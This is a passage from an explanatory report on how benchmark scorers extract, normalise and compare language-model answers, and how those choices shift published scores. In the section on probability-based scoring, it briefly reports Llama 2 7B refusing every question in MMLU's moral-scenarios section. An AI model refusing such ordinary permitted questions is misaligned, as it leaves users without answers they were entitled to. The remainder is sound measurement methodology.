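# How post-processing of language-model outputs changes benchmark scores

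## How a model's text becomes a score

A benchmark tests a language model on a fixed set of questions or tasks, most of which have a reference answer that counts as correct. The model responds in text, but the published result is usually a single number, such as the share of questions it got right. To produce that number, software first has to work out what the model's answer was. This step, called post-processing, extracts the answer from the surrounding sentences, rewrites it in a standard form and sometimes assigns it to one of a fixed list of labels. Two research groups can post-process identical text differently and publish different scores for the same model, with gaps ranging from a few points to most of the scale.

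In this report, the raw output is the text exactly as the model produced it. The scorer is the whole process that turns the raw output into a mark of right or wrong.

### One answer, step by step

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems with 1,319 questions in its test set. One of them, which UK Government BEIS, a code account of the British government, prints in the documentation for its version of the test, concerns a woman named Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make every day? The reference answer is 18. Suppose a model replies:

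> Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, so 16 − 7 = 9 are left to sell. At $2 each they bring in 9 × 2 = 18, so she has $18.00 left at the end of the day.

A human reader can tell at once that this reply is correct, but a program that compares strings will mark it wrong because the reply is a paragraph and the reference answer is two digits.

The first step is extraction. An extractor is the rule or model that picks out the part of the output to treat as the final answer. It is often a regular expression, a pattern that describes a class of strings, such as an optional minus sign followed by digits. The widely used open-source program lm-evaluation-harness calls such steps filters, and its documentation page *Filters* gives the example `The answer is (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`, which matches the words "The answer is" followed directly by a number and keeps the number. Janet's reply never uses those words, so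 the pattern matches nothing and the scorer has an invalid answer, an output from which it obtains no permitted answer. Even with the phrase added, "The answer is $18.00" would fail because the pattern doesn't allow a dollar sign before the number. A cruder extractor that takes the last number in the text would have returned 18.00.

Evaluators can try to avoid the problem by specifying an answer format in the prompt. The UK version includes an instruction to finish with a line consisting of "ANSWER:" and the answer, which makes extraction easy whenever the model follows it. How often a model does so is called its format compliance, and it measures a different skill from arithmetic.

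The second step is normalisation, which means rewriting the answer and the reference in a standard form. The sample settings for an exact comparison in lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* ignore commas and dollar signs. They turn "$18.00" into "18.00", which still doesn't match "18" unless another rule treats both as numbers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) lists 18, $18, 18.0 and a sentence ending in 18 as forms one correct answer can take. A scorer without a rule for each of them will mark some of them wrong.

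Arithmetic answers need no further processing, but many benchmarks permit only certain answers, such as the options A to D or a handful of categories. These benchmarks need label mapping, which assigns a free-text answer to one of the permitted answers. The mapping can take several steps. The scorer for *SAHM* (2026), a benchmark of financial and Shari'ah-compliant reasoning in Arabic, strips diacritics and converts Eastern Arabic digits to Western ones. It then looks for the first explicit mention of an answer, which may be a Latin letter, an Arabic letter, the spelled-out name of an Arabic letter or a number from 1 to 4.

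Now the scorer can compare. For a number or a letter the usual test is exact match: the two strings are identical or the answer is wrong. Exact match is harsh on answers of several words, so benchmarks with short phrases as answers often use F1, which gives partial credit for overlap. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the words in the reference that occur in the model's answer. F1 combines them:

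F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Post-processing reaches into this number too. *Rank4Gen* (2026), a paper on choosing documents for a model to read before it answers, follows a common convention under which both strings lose their capitals, punctuation and English articles before the count. Take the reference "the Eiffel Tower" and the answer "Eiffel Tower in Paris". Without its article the reference has two words, both of them in the answer, so recall is 1, precision is 2/4 and F1 is 0.67. If the scorer keeps the article, recall drops to 2/3 and F1 to 0.57. (In tasks with labels, researchers compute F1 for each label instead. Precision is then the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall the share of items deserving it that got it.)

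The last step is averaging. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions, so a single answer on GSM8K changes the score by about 0.08 percentage points. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a fall from 80% to 72% is eight percentage points, but ten percent in relative terms. Evaluators also have to choose a denominator rule, which determines whether invalid answers count in the total. The calculations below include them as wrong answers.

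### What scoring errors do to the total

A scorer can make two kinds of error. A false rejection marks a correct answer wrong, as the example pattern does with Janet's $18.00. A false acceptance marks a wrong answer right. This happens when a model states the right number before reaching a wrong conclusion and the extractor picks up the earlier number. It should happen more easily with four options than with open-ended numbers, because a letter extracted by mistake still has a fair chance of being correct.

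Let *a* be the true accuracy, the share of questions that a careful human reader would say the model got right. Let *r* be the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then, on average,

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The first term counts the correct answers that the scorer accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and the scorer has *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.02. The scorer rejects 80 of the 800 correct answers, leaving 720, and accepts 4 of the 200 wrong ones. The published accuracy is 724 out of 1,000, or 72.4%, which is 7.6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy because of scoring errors alone.

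The error depends on the model's accuracy. Subtracting *a* from both sides gives an error of *f* − *a*(*r* + *f*), which is zero when *a* = *f*/(*r* + *f*). Below that point the scorer overstates ability, because there are many wrong answers to accept and few right ones to reject, and above it the scorer understates ability. With the rates just used, the crossing point is 16.7%, so nearly any model worth testing gets too low a score. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through a much more lenient scorer, with *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.30, for which the crossing point is 75%.

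| True accuracy | Measured, *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.02 | Measured, *r* = 0.10 and *f* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 36.0% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 78.0% |
| 95% | 85.6% | 87.0% |

Both scorers also shrink the differences between models. Two models with true scores of 50% and 80% differ by 26.4 points under the first scorer and 18 under the second, instead of 30.

None of this is new mathematics. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to evaluations in which a second language model marks the answers, but the algebra does not depend on what does the marking and holds equally for a regular expression. Anyone who knows *r* and *f* can also run it backwards:

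*a* = (measured accuracy − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

For the first scorer that gives (0.724 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.80, as it should. The difficulty is knowing *r* and *f*, since someone has to read a sample of outputs and mark them by hand. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. For the lenient scorer and a measured score of 30%, Lee and colleagues put the cost at roughly 200 hand-marked answers to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points. (A measured 30% under those rates, incidentally, corresponds to a true accuracy of zero.)

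The two rates used in the correction depend on both the scorer and the model, so rates measured on one model's outputs may be wrong for another. For example, a model that always ends its replies as instructed will have a lower *r* than one that keeps writing after the answer.

### Re-scoring and re-running

Re-scoring means applying a different scorer to stored outputs without running the model again. It is the cleanest way to isolate a scorer's effect, because the text stays fixed and any change in the score comes from the change in scorer. When Verma ran one stored set of GSM8K outputs through three extractors, accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37% depending only on the extractor. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, treats a score as the product of a chain of stages. It distinguishes re-scoring from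 "re-generation", in which a change to an earlier stage makes the model write new text.

Re-running a model does not guarantee that a change in score comes from the extractor, if only because the model's outputs vary from one run to the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tried several prompts and sampling settings with one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much. Someone who changed the prompt and the extractor together and saw a six-point gain could not tell how much of it came from each change.

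A limit on answer length can change a score before post-processing begins. Verma also varied the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model Qwen3-8B could write per GSM8K answer. With the same extraction rule throughout, accuracy was 0.08% at 8 tokens and 93.18% at 1,024. This difference is far larger than most extractors produce. It arose because the 8-token limit cut off every reply, usually before the model had written an answer that an extractor could find.

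Some scores depend on new text from the model as well as on extraction from its first reply. When the *Rank4Gen* scorer cannot find the answer marker in a reply, the software prompts the model again at a higher temperature (a setting that makes the output more random), for up to three attempts in all. This handles unreadable answers, but it also gives the model another try at the question. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, also has a second, more permissive round of parsing, but that round rereads the stored replies and calls no model.

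Re-scoring a model's outputs takes little effort, and the common tools support it. *Scoring Workflow*, the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes a single command that applies a new scorer to a saved log and by default adds the new scores beside the old ones. lm-evaluation-harness can run several chains of filters over one set of outputs and report results for each. In its GSM8K example, the model answers every question 64 times, and the software reports separate accuracies for the first answer, a majority vote over eight answers and a majority vote over all 64.

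Re-scoring cannot show how the model would have done with a prompt written for the new extractor. If the original prompt never asked for an "ANSWER:" line, a scorer that requires one will fail almost every response. That result is exact, but it mostly reflects the mismatch between prompt and extractor. The International Network's guidance similarly distinguishes scoring criteria, which should always be the same for all the models being compared, from prompts, which may reasonably differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do.

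### Why readers seldom see it

A paper that reports "72.4% accuracy on GSM8K" names the dataset and the metric. The extraction pattern, the normalisation rules and the denominator rule are usually described elsewhere, if at all. *ScopeBench*, *SAHM* and *Rank4Gen* describe theirs in appendices, and they disclose more than many papers do. Often the only full description is the code itself, and the next group may not run that code. Epoch AI notes that GPQA-Diamond's creators released evaluation code with it, but that practitioners now generally write their own, which typically finds the answer with regular expressions that each group can adjust.

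Berriche and colleagues compared the documentation of their eight benchmarks with the released code on nine settings each, from the prompt template to the rule for averaging. Of the 72 settings, the documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the code on another 8, so 61% could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. Only one of the eight benchmarks had a documented denominator rule. In another, the documentation specified exact matching for a task on identifying attackers, but the released scorer also gave credit for naming a related group. A third rescales its errors with a constant of 7.7 that appears in a configuration file but not in the paper.

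Not every undocumented scorer distorts its results. Seventeen of the 21 models in *ScopeBench* produced no unreadable answers on any task, and Epoch AI found that developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores agree with independent runs despite the separate implementations. But readers cannot tell from a published score whether the scorer distorted it, and the information needed to check is not yet routinely published. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in its 2026 call for comments on the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

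## Finding the final answer in the text

Extraction is the scorer's first step, and later steps cannot correct an extraction error. If the extractor returns 7 from a reply that concludes with 18, normalisation cannot recover the 18. Most extractors look for a marker, a box, or a number or letter in a certain position, or try several of these in turn.

### Common extraction rules

The strictest rule requires a marker. GSM8K's own scoring code, described in *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), looks for the first `####` followed by one space and a number, removes any commas, and compares the result with the reference. For the question about Janet's ducks, it accepts `#### 18`. `Answer: 18` has no marker, and `#### $18` has a dollar sign where the pattern needs a digit, so both count as wrong. Such failures can be common. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on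 skipping model layers to save time, applied a marker rule to an ordinary chat version of Llama-3-8B and found no usable answer in 271 of its 1,319 GSM8K replies, about a fifth.

Two rules with the same marker can still disagree about which occurrence counts. The GSM8K code takes the first. The scorer in XTuner, a toolkit for training language models, takes the last, and searches only the final 300 characters of the reply. Taking the last works better when a model corrects itself, and taking the first works better when a model answers and then starts on another problem. (XTuner's code also deletes dollar signs from the number it has extracted. This does nothing, because its pattern never lets a dollar sign through.)

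Mathematics benchmarks often use `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around a formula, to mark the final answer. By default, the software documented in NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)* takes the last box in the reply. NVIDIA advises against changing this because most models have been trained to box their mathematical answers, and many will do so even if the prompt asks for another format. Boxes are less dependable on multiple-choice questions. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) describes two models that correctly answered a question about a runner's average speed. One ended its reply with `\boxed{B}` and the other with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A rule that reads only boxes finds no answer in the second reply.

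Taking the last number in the reply avoids the need for a marker. This rule gets 18 from `#### $18`, but it fails whenever another number follows the answer. In 2.9% of its replies, the layer-skipping model in *vSkipper* stated its confidence after the answer, so a reply that ended with `#### 594` and then `Confidence: 95%` yielded 95. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on packing text into fewer tokens, a model with 14 billion parameters followed its answer with an unrelated new problem in 275 of 1,319 replies. Its score was 49% under the last-number rule and 66% under the marker rule.

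For multiple-choice questions, the simplest rule takes the first option letter. It works on "B, because the current halves" but returns A from "A common mistake is to choose B; the answer is C." A stricter version accepts a letter only at the start of the reply. Berriche and colleagues applied this version to stored replies on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark whose released scorer computes three results, with none marked as official. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the reference and 80.0% when only the beginning did, because it often gave the correct letter and then kept writing.

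Other extractors take the last letter instead, which can also fail. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reply in which the last standalone capital letter was the unit C in the text of an option. The paper also discusses questions that ask which statement is *not* correct. On these, a rule that searches for the phrase "is correct" may pick an option that the model has just ruled out.

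Many scorers try several rules in order, since each rule fails on replies that another can handle. For GSM8K, the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cascade that looks first for `###` or `####`, then for "ANSWER:", then "answer is", then phrases such as "final answer", and finally for a number from the end of the text. Some cascades use a language model first and the patterns as a fallback, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026).

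*zip2zip++* and *vSkipper* both ended up using a two-step cascade, which takes the marked number if there is one and the last number otherwise. It extracts 594 from the reply with the confidence statement and 21 from `#### $21`. On the 14-billion-parameter model it gave 70%, more than either rule gave alone. It still returns 126 from "She makes $18 a day, or $126 a week", which has no marker and ends with the wrong number.

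The cascade mattered more in *vSkipper*, because the two simple rules failed mostly on different models. The marker rule missed 20.5% of the ordinary model's replies and 9.2% of the layer-skipping model's. The last-number rule misread replies only from the layer-skipping model. As a result, skipping layers appeared to lower the score by 5.53 percentage points under the last-number rule and to raise it by 5.31 under the marker rule. Under the cascade, the measured drop was 3.26 points.

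An extractor can also return nothing when the reply is unclear. *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* uses a second extractor that recognises marked answers, boxes and explicit statements. It leaves the reply unresolved unless all the answers it recognises agree. Lyu likewise accepts only explicitly stated answers, and found one in 87% to 88% of the outputs behind the paper's main result.

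The HQQ extractor extracts an answer before comparing it with the reference, so it cannot choose a candidate because it matches. The reply about Janet's ducks contains the numbers 3, 4, 7, 16, 9, 2 and 18, so a scorer that accepted any reply containing the reference would have marked it correct if the reference were any of these numbers.

### The filters in lm-evaluation-harness

The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness describes extraction as a chain of filters. The software keeps a list of raw replies for each question, usually containing just one. Each filter takes all these lists, changes the replies and passes on lists arranged in the same way. In a typical chain, `regex` searches each reply for a pattern, then `take_first` reduces each list to a single reply for scoring.

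Small differences between patterns can change the extracted answer. One example in the documentation captures `[0-9\.\,]+` after "The answer is", and another captures `[0-9\.\,]*[0-9]+`. Given "The answer is 18.", the first returns "18." and the second returns "18", because the second pattern has to end on a digit. Another example, in lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Metrics & Filters*, returns the first run of digits in the reply, or an empty string if there are none. From the reply about Janet's ducks, it would return 3. The rule makes more sense in its original setting, where the model has to stop at the first line break and so has little room to show its working.

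Many papers report GSM8K results under two of the harness's filter names, `strict-match` and `flexible-extract`. In the standard GSM8K task, `strict-match` requires `####` followed by a number, and `flexible-extract` takes the last number. But these names mean different things in different tasks. For example, *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) used the harness's chain-of-thought version of GSM8K, where `strict-match` looks for "The answer is" followed by a number.

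Readers can't tell from the name `strict-match` alone what the model had to write, because the pattern behind it varies. Jo and colleagues used another pattern for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their printed pattern keeps everything after "The answer is" on that line except the last character, presumably to drop a full stop. It therefore extracts C from "The answer is C." but returns an empty string if the full stop is missing. In the documentation's own example, the chain called "strict" searches for digits, while the one called "flexible" compares the entire reply with the reference, ignoring capitals.

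Filters of this kind at least give the same result every time. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* checked its 13,428 saved extractions against the harness's code, and all of them matched.

### One set of outputs, three scores

Verma provides the cleanest measurement of how the choice of extraction rule affects scores. Qwen3-8B answered all 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, with a limit of 512 tokens per reply and greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). Verma then ran three extractors over the same stored replies.

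| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| "Answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule found 33 fewer correct answers than the last-number rule. Verma inspected the replies and found that some continued after the marker or gave the final value later, so the marker rule missed the correct number.

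The third rule did far worse, although it looks the most flexible. It tries a series of patterns in order, and the early ones also matched intermediate arithmetic. If a reply shows its working on separate lines, a search for a number after an equals sign can stop at `3 + 4 = 7` and return 7. The last step is the last-number rule, so the two rules can differ only on replies where an earlier pattern matched. The early patterns therefore caused a net loss of 472 correct answers compared with using the last-number rule alone.

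Verma did not grade the replies by hand, so the true accuracy is unknown. The highest of the three scores is probably the closest to it, since a number extracted by mistake will seldom match the reference answer. Taking the last number is not always the best rule, though. On the 14-billion-parameter model in *zip2zip++*, it scored 17 points below the marker rule.

Verma's figures also include two other runs of the same model on the same questions, with the same 512-token limit. Their "strict" accuracies are 92.04% and 91.96%, higher than all three scores in the table. Something other than the limit must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the definition of "strict".

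### Reading probabilities instead of text

Multiple-choice benchmarks can avoid extraction altogether. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The scorer can stop the model where the answer should begin, for example after "Answer:", and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D. The most probable of the four letters counts as the model's answer, so the scorer has no text to search and never gets an invalid answer.

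The method assumes that the model was about to write a letter. Suppose the probabilities for the next token are 5% for A, 20% for B, 10% for C, 2% for D and 50% for "Sure". The scorer records B, although the model would most likely have written "Sure" and might then have answered C after some reasoning.

This was a reasonable approach for early language models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, point out that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for their text to be worth interpreting. Later models were trained to follow instructions and hold conversations, so they could begin their replies in more varied ways.

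In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) told six chat models to give only a single letter. They then compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the text, which they identified with a trained classifier. The table shows their MMLU results and those for Gemma 7B from *Look at the Text*.

| Model | First letter and text disagree | Accuracy from first letter | Accuracy from text |
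|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two methods chose different answers on more than half of the questions. Their scores were only six points apart because many of the disagreements were between two wrong answers or cancelled each other out. Gemma usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter was the third token. Reading the letter probabilities there made its answers slightly more consistent, but its text answers were still more consistent. When Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the text answers of Gemma and Llama 2 also changed less than their first-letter answers,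 while Mistral showed no difference.

The prompt can bias the first-letter method towards one option. Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested the models on opinion-survey questions, and one version of the prompt showed the required format with a dummy question whose answer was C. With that prompt, C was Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter about 85% of the time, although its text answers were spread more evenly.

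Scoring the text does not always give the truer result. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it scored zero there when its text was graded, although the first-letter method still recorded an answer to each question. Refusals should count when measuring what users will get from the model, but the probabilities may be more informative about its knowledge of the subject.

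Verma's more recent comparison suggests that the method itself still works if the prompt suits it. It tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Prompt | How the scorer got the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat format, no worked examples | Extracted from text | 77.20% |
| Chat format, five worked examples | Extracted from text | 75.20% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Probabilities of the options | 75.80% |
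| Chat format | Probabilities of the letters at the first position | 21.10% |

Three of the results lie within two points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The fourth, 21.10%, is below the 25% expected from random guessing. The scorer looked for a letter at the first position of the reply, but with the chat format the model did not reliably put one there, so this score is a very poor measure of what the model knows. The prompts also differed between these results, whereas the GSM8K experiment re-scored a single set of outputs.

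The size of the problem varies by model. When Verma repeated the comparison of text and probabilities in the chat format, the gap was 12.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 on Mistral-7B, compared with 56 on Qwen3-14B. Verma did not establish why the gaps differ. The small gap on Mistral fits the 2024 results, in which the first letter and the text disagreed far less often for the two Mistral 7B models than for the Llama 2 model of the same size.

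### Extraction from reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, make both approaches harder. Their first token is part of the working, so its probabilities provide little information about the answer, and the working contains many numbers and letters that an extractor can mistake for the final answer. Jo and colleagues tested five such models: three sizes of Qwen3, and two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They compared the harness's `strict-match` and `flexible-extract` with a rule that required a format specified in the prompt and with more elaborate patterns of their own. The table below gives the GSM8K scores in percent, with their proposed remedy, answer regeneration, in the last row.

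| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strict-match` | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| `flexible-extract` | 33.3 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 69.2 | 85.1 |
| Format specified in prompt | 93.5 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 54.8 | 85.8 |
| Variants of "the answer is" | 89.6 | 87.6 | 91.9 | 63.1 | 83.4 |
| Answer regeneration | 95.0 | 93.8 | 91.1 | 76.0 | 91.1 |

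Qwen3-32B appears to be much worse at grade-school arithmetic than either of the R1 models under `flexible-extract`, but it beats both under the two rules below that one in the table. The third row differs in more than the extractor, because the instruction about format changed the prompt and therefore the replies. The choice of rule also affected scores on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more answer options, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 15.3% to 72.1% depending on the rule. On MMLU itself, the smallest Qwen3 model ranked first of the three under `strict-match` but last under the patterns that Jo and colleagues built from `strict-match`.

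### Asking the model to restate its answer

Answer regeneration calls the model a second time instead of searching its reasoning for the final answer. The software adds the word "Answer:" after the original prompt and the model's full reply, then gives all of it back to the model with its reasoning mode switched off. On multiple-choice questions, the scorer then compares the probabilities of the options, as it would for a model that does not reason. On open questions, the model writes a short answer, from which a simple rule can extract the result.

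Regeneration raised every model's MMLU score by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best hand-written rule. On GSM8K it raised the scores of four of the five models, while Qwen3-8B got 91.1% with regeneration and 91.9% with the best rule. A higher score does not show that a method reads replies more accurately, so Jo and colleagues identified the model's answer by hand in 300 MMLU replies on which the two methods disagreed. Regeneration agreed with the human reading far more often than the rule did. In the same kind of check on GSM8K, regeneration was right in 16.3% of the disagreements, the rule in 6.1%, and neither in the rest.

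Jo and colleagues also argue that regeneration must be more accurate because it gives larger models higher MMLU scores across the three Qwen3 models, as one would expect. This is weaker evidence because it assumes that larger models do better, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

Regeneration is still post-processing if the second call only extracts an answer that is already in the reply. An experiment that used other models for the second call suggests that this is mostly what happens. When Qwen3-0.6B restated the answers of Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times its size, the MMLU score was 86.3%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B restated its own answers. The smaller model could hardly have scored 86.3% on its own, so it must have taken nearly all of its answers from the larger model's reasoning.

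But the second call can also give an answer when the first did not. In between 2.8% and 6.8% of the MMLU replies, the model hit the token limit or began repeating itself before it had finished reasoning. The best extraction rule found no valid answer in more than half of these unfinished replies from R1-Qwen3-8B. Regeneration always produces one, because it picks the option with the highest probability.

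The published figures limit how much of the gain could have come from completing unfinished replies. Only 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's replies were unfinished, and the best rule already got 37.1% of those right, so completing the rest could have added at most 1.8 points of its five-point gain. For R1-Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives a maximum of 5.1 points, more than its whole gain of 3.1. The score can also depend on which model restates the answers. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it restated its own answers and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated them.

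Regeneration is better classed as a second run of the model than as post-processing, because it needs new computation and its result can depend on which model restates the answer. Still, it mostly involves reading the original response and keeps the original reasoning, so it changes less than the fresh attempts that *Rank4Gen* allows after an unreadable reply. Jo and colleagues recommend using the model under test for both calls, because they see giving a final answer as part of what the benchmark should measure.

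## Normalising answers before they are compared

After an extractor returns an answer, normalisation rules determine which differences from the reference are ignored, such as capital letters or a trailing ".00". Even a one-line rule reflects a judgement that the difference does not change the answer's meaning.

A bad normalisation rule is easy to miss because adding it to the end of a chain of rules cannot lower an exact-match score. The scorer applies the normaliser *N* to the model's answer *x* and the reference *y*, and marks the answer correct if *N*(*x*) = *N*(*y*). If the two strings already match, the new rule changes both in the same way, so they still match. If they don't, the rule may make them match, either because it correctly accepts a right answer that was previously rejected or because it wrongly accepts a wrong one. Both raise the score, so a higher score is not evidence that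 the rule is good.

### String rules

The simplest rules edit characters. Each of the five below correctly merges some answers but can also merge answers that should stay distinct.

| Rule | A pair it should merge | A pair it should not |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore capitals | Paris, paris | Polish, polish |
| Delete commas | 1,319 and 1319 | 1,2 and 12 |
| Delete punctuation | U.S. and US | -5 and 5 |
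| Delete articles | the Eiffel Tower, Eiffel Tower | vitamin A, vitamin |
| Delete units | 18 dollars, 18 | 5 km, 5 m |

A rule that makes two different answers look the same can be harmless on one test set and cause errors on another. Deleting commas is safe on GSM8K, where every answer is a single number, but not on algebra problems with two solutions, where "1,2" would become 12. The order of the rules also matters. A scorer that lowercases text before removing articles turns "Vitamin A" into "vitamin", and one that deletes full stops before reading numbers turns 1.5 into 15.

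### Symbolic comparison

With mathematical answers, string rules have the opposite problem of merging too little. One half can appear as 1/2, 0.5, 2/4 or `\frac{1}{2}`, and no list of character edits will cover every form of every value. Symbolic comparison instead uses a computer-algebra program to parse each answer into a mathematical expression and test whether the two expressions are equal. For example, the program can subtract one from the other and check that the result simplifies to zero, as it does for 1/2 and 0.5.

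Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much normalisation can affect scores. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of its tests, MATH-Hard, contained 1,324 difficult high-school and university problems. The model was given five worked examples and had to end its reply with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The scorer extracted the text in the position of [ANSWER], parsed it with the computer-algebra library SymPy and compared it symbolically with the reference answer, but any of these three steps could fail.

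| Step | Example | Old scorer | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's" followed by 1/9 | nothing found | 1/9 |
| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | nothing found | 5 |
| Parsing | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
| Parsing | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | nothing found | the union of two intervals |
| Parsing | 100% | nothing found | 1 |
| Comparison | 1/3 and 0.333333 | different | equal |
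| Comparison | k = 1 and 1 | different | equal |
| Comparison | {1} ∪ {1, 4} and {1, 4} | different | equal |

The third row could also have led to false acceptances. The old scorer reduced the equation of a plane to 0, presumably by keeping only what followed the equals sign. If it parsed the reference the same way, it would have accepted any plane equation that ended in "= 0".

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced this scorer with its own Math-Verify by changing three lines of code, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. It presumably reused the stored replies, since running the models again would have been expensive. The average model was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose most, by 8.27 points, and prealgebra scores rose by 6.93. Hugging Face thinks this is because answers in those subjects are often sets or matrices. A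 few models gained nearly 90 points in those subjects.

The gains varied widely between model families. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box and the old extractor did not extract boxed answers. Nvidia's AceMath models rose to the top of the mathematics ranking. In the overall ranking, which averaged in other tests, the top four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

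The 4.66-point gain combines the effects of better extraction, parsing and comparison, which Hugging Face did not measure separately. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from extraction, so its old score mostly reflected how well it followed the required answer format. Hugging Face also did not publish a hand-marked sample to show how many wrong answers Math-Verify accepts. Some of the answers it treats as equal are debatable. A teacher who asked for an exact value would reject 0.333333 for 1/3, and 100% equals 1 when the question asks for a probability but not when it asks for a percentage. Still, the new scores on the leaderboard, which has since closed, are probably much closer to the truth for Qwen, whose old results were suspiciously far below those its developers reported.

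### Word error rate

The best-documented cases of normalisation hiding real errors come from speech recognition, where a model turns a recording into text. The usual score is word error rate, which compares the model's transcript with a human one:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* counts substitutions, where the transcript has a different word from the reference. *D* counts deletions, where a word is missing, and *I* counts insertions, where the transcript has an extra word. *N* is the number of words in the reference. Software looks for the smallest number of these edits that turns one text into the other. A lower rate is better.

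The formula weights every edit equally. Li and Ray (2026) illustrate this with the sentence "this is a cat" in *mu-bench*, a benchmark of phone calls in five languages. "This is the cat" and "this is a cap" each contain one substitution in four words, so both have an error rate of 25%, although only the second changes what the sentence is about.

The error rate can exceed 100%. Each substitution or deletion uses up one word of the reference, so together they can't outnumber *N*, but a model can insert any number of words. The speech company Deepgram points out that "book shelf" counts as two errors, one substitution and one insertion, if the reference has "bookshelf". If "bookshelf" is the whole reference, the error rate is 2/1, or 200%.

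Most readers would not call "book shelf" an error, which is why nearly everyone normalises transcripts before computing the rate. Normalisation can change more here than under exact match, because splitting or joining words can alter *N* as well as the number of errors. A rule can therefore raise or lower the rate.

### How the Whisper normaliser removes vowels

OpenAI released its speech-recognition model Whisper in 2022, along with the code it had used to normalise transcripts. Whisper writes punctuation and capitals, which most earlier systems left out, so a fair comparison had to ignore them. The English version of the code also deletes fillers such as "um", expands "won't" to "will not", converts British spellings to American ones and turns spelled-out numbers into digits. For other languages, OpenAI wrote only a few general steps. The Whisper paper, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale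 Weak Supervision* (2022), attributes this to "our lack of linguistic knowledge".

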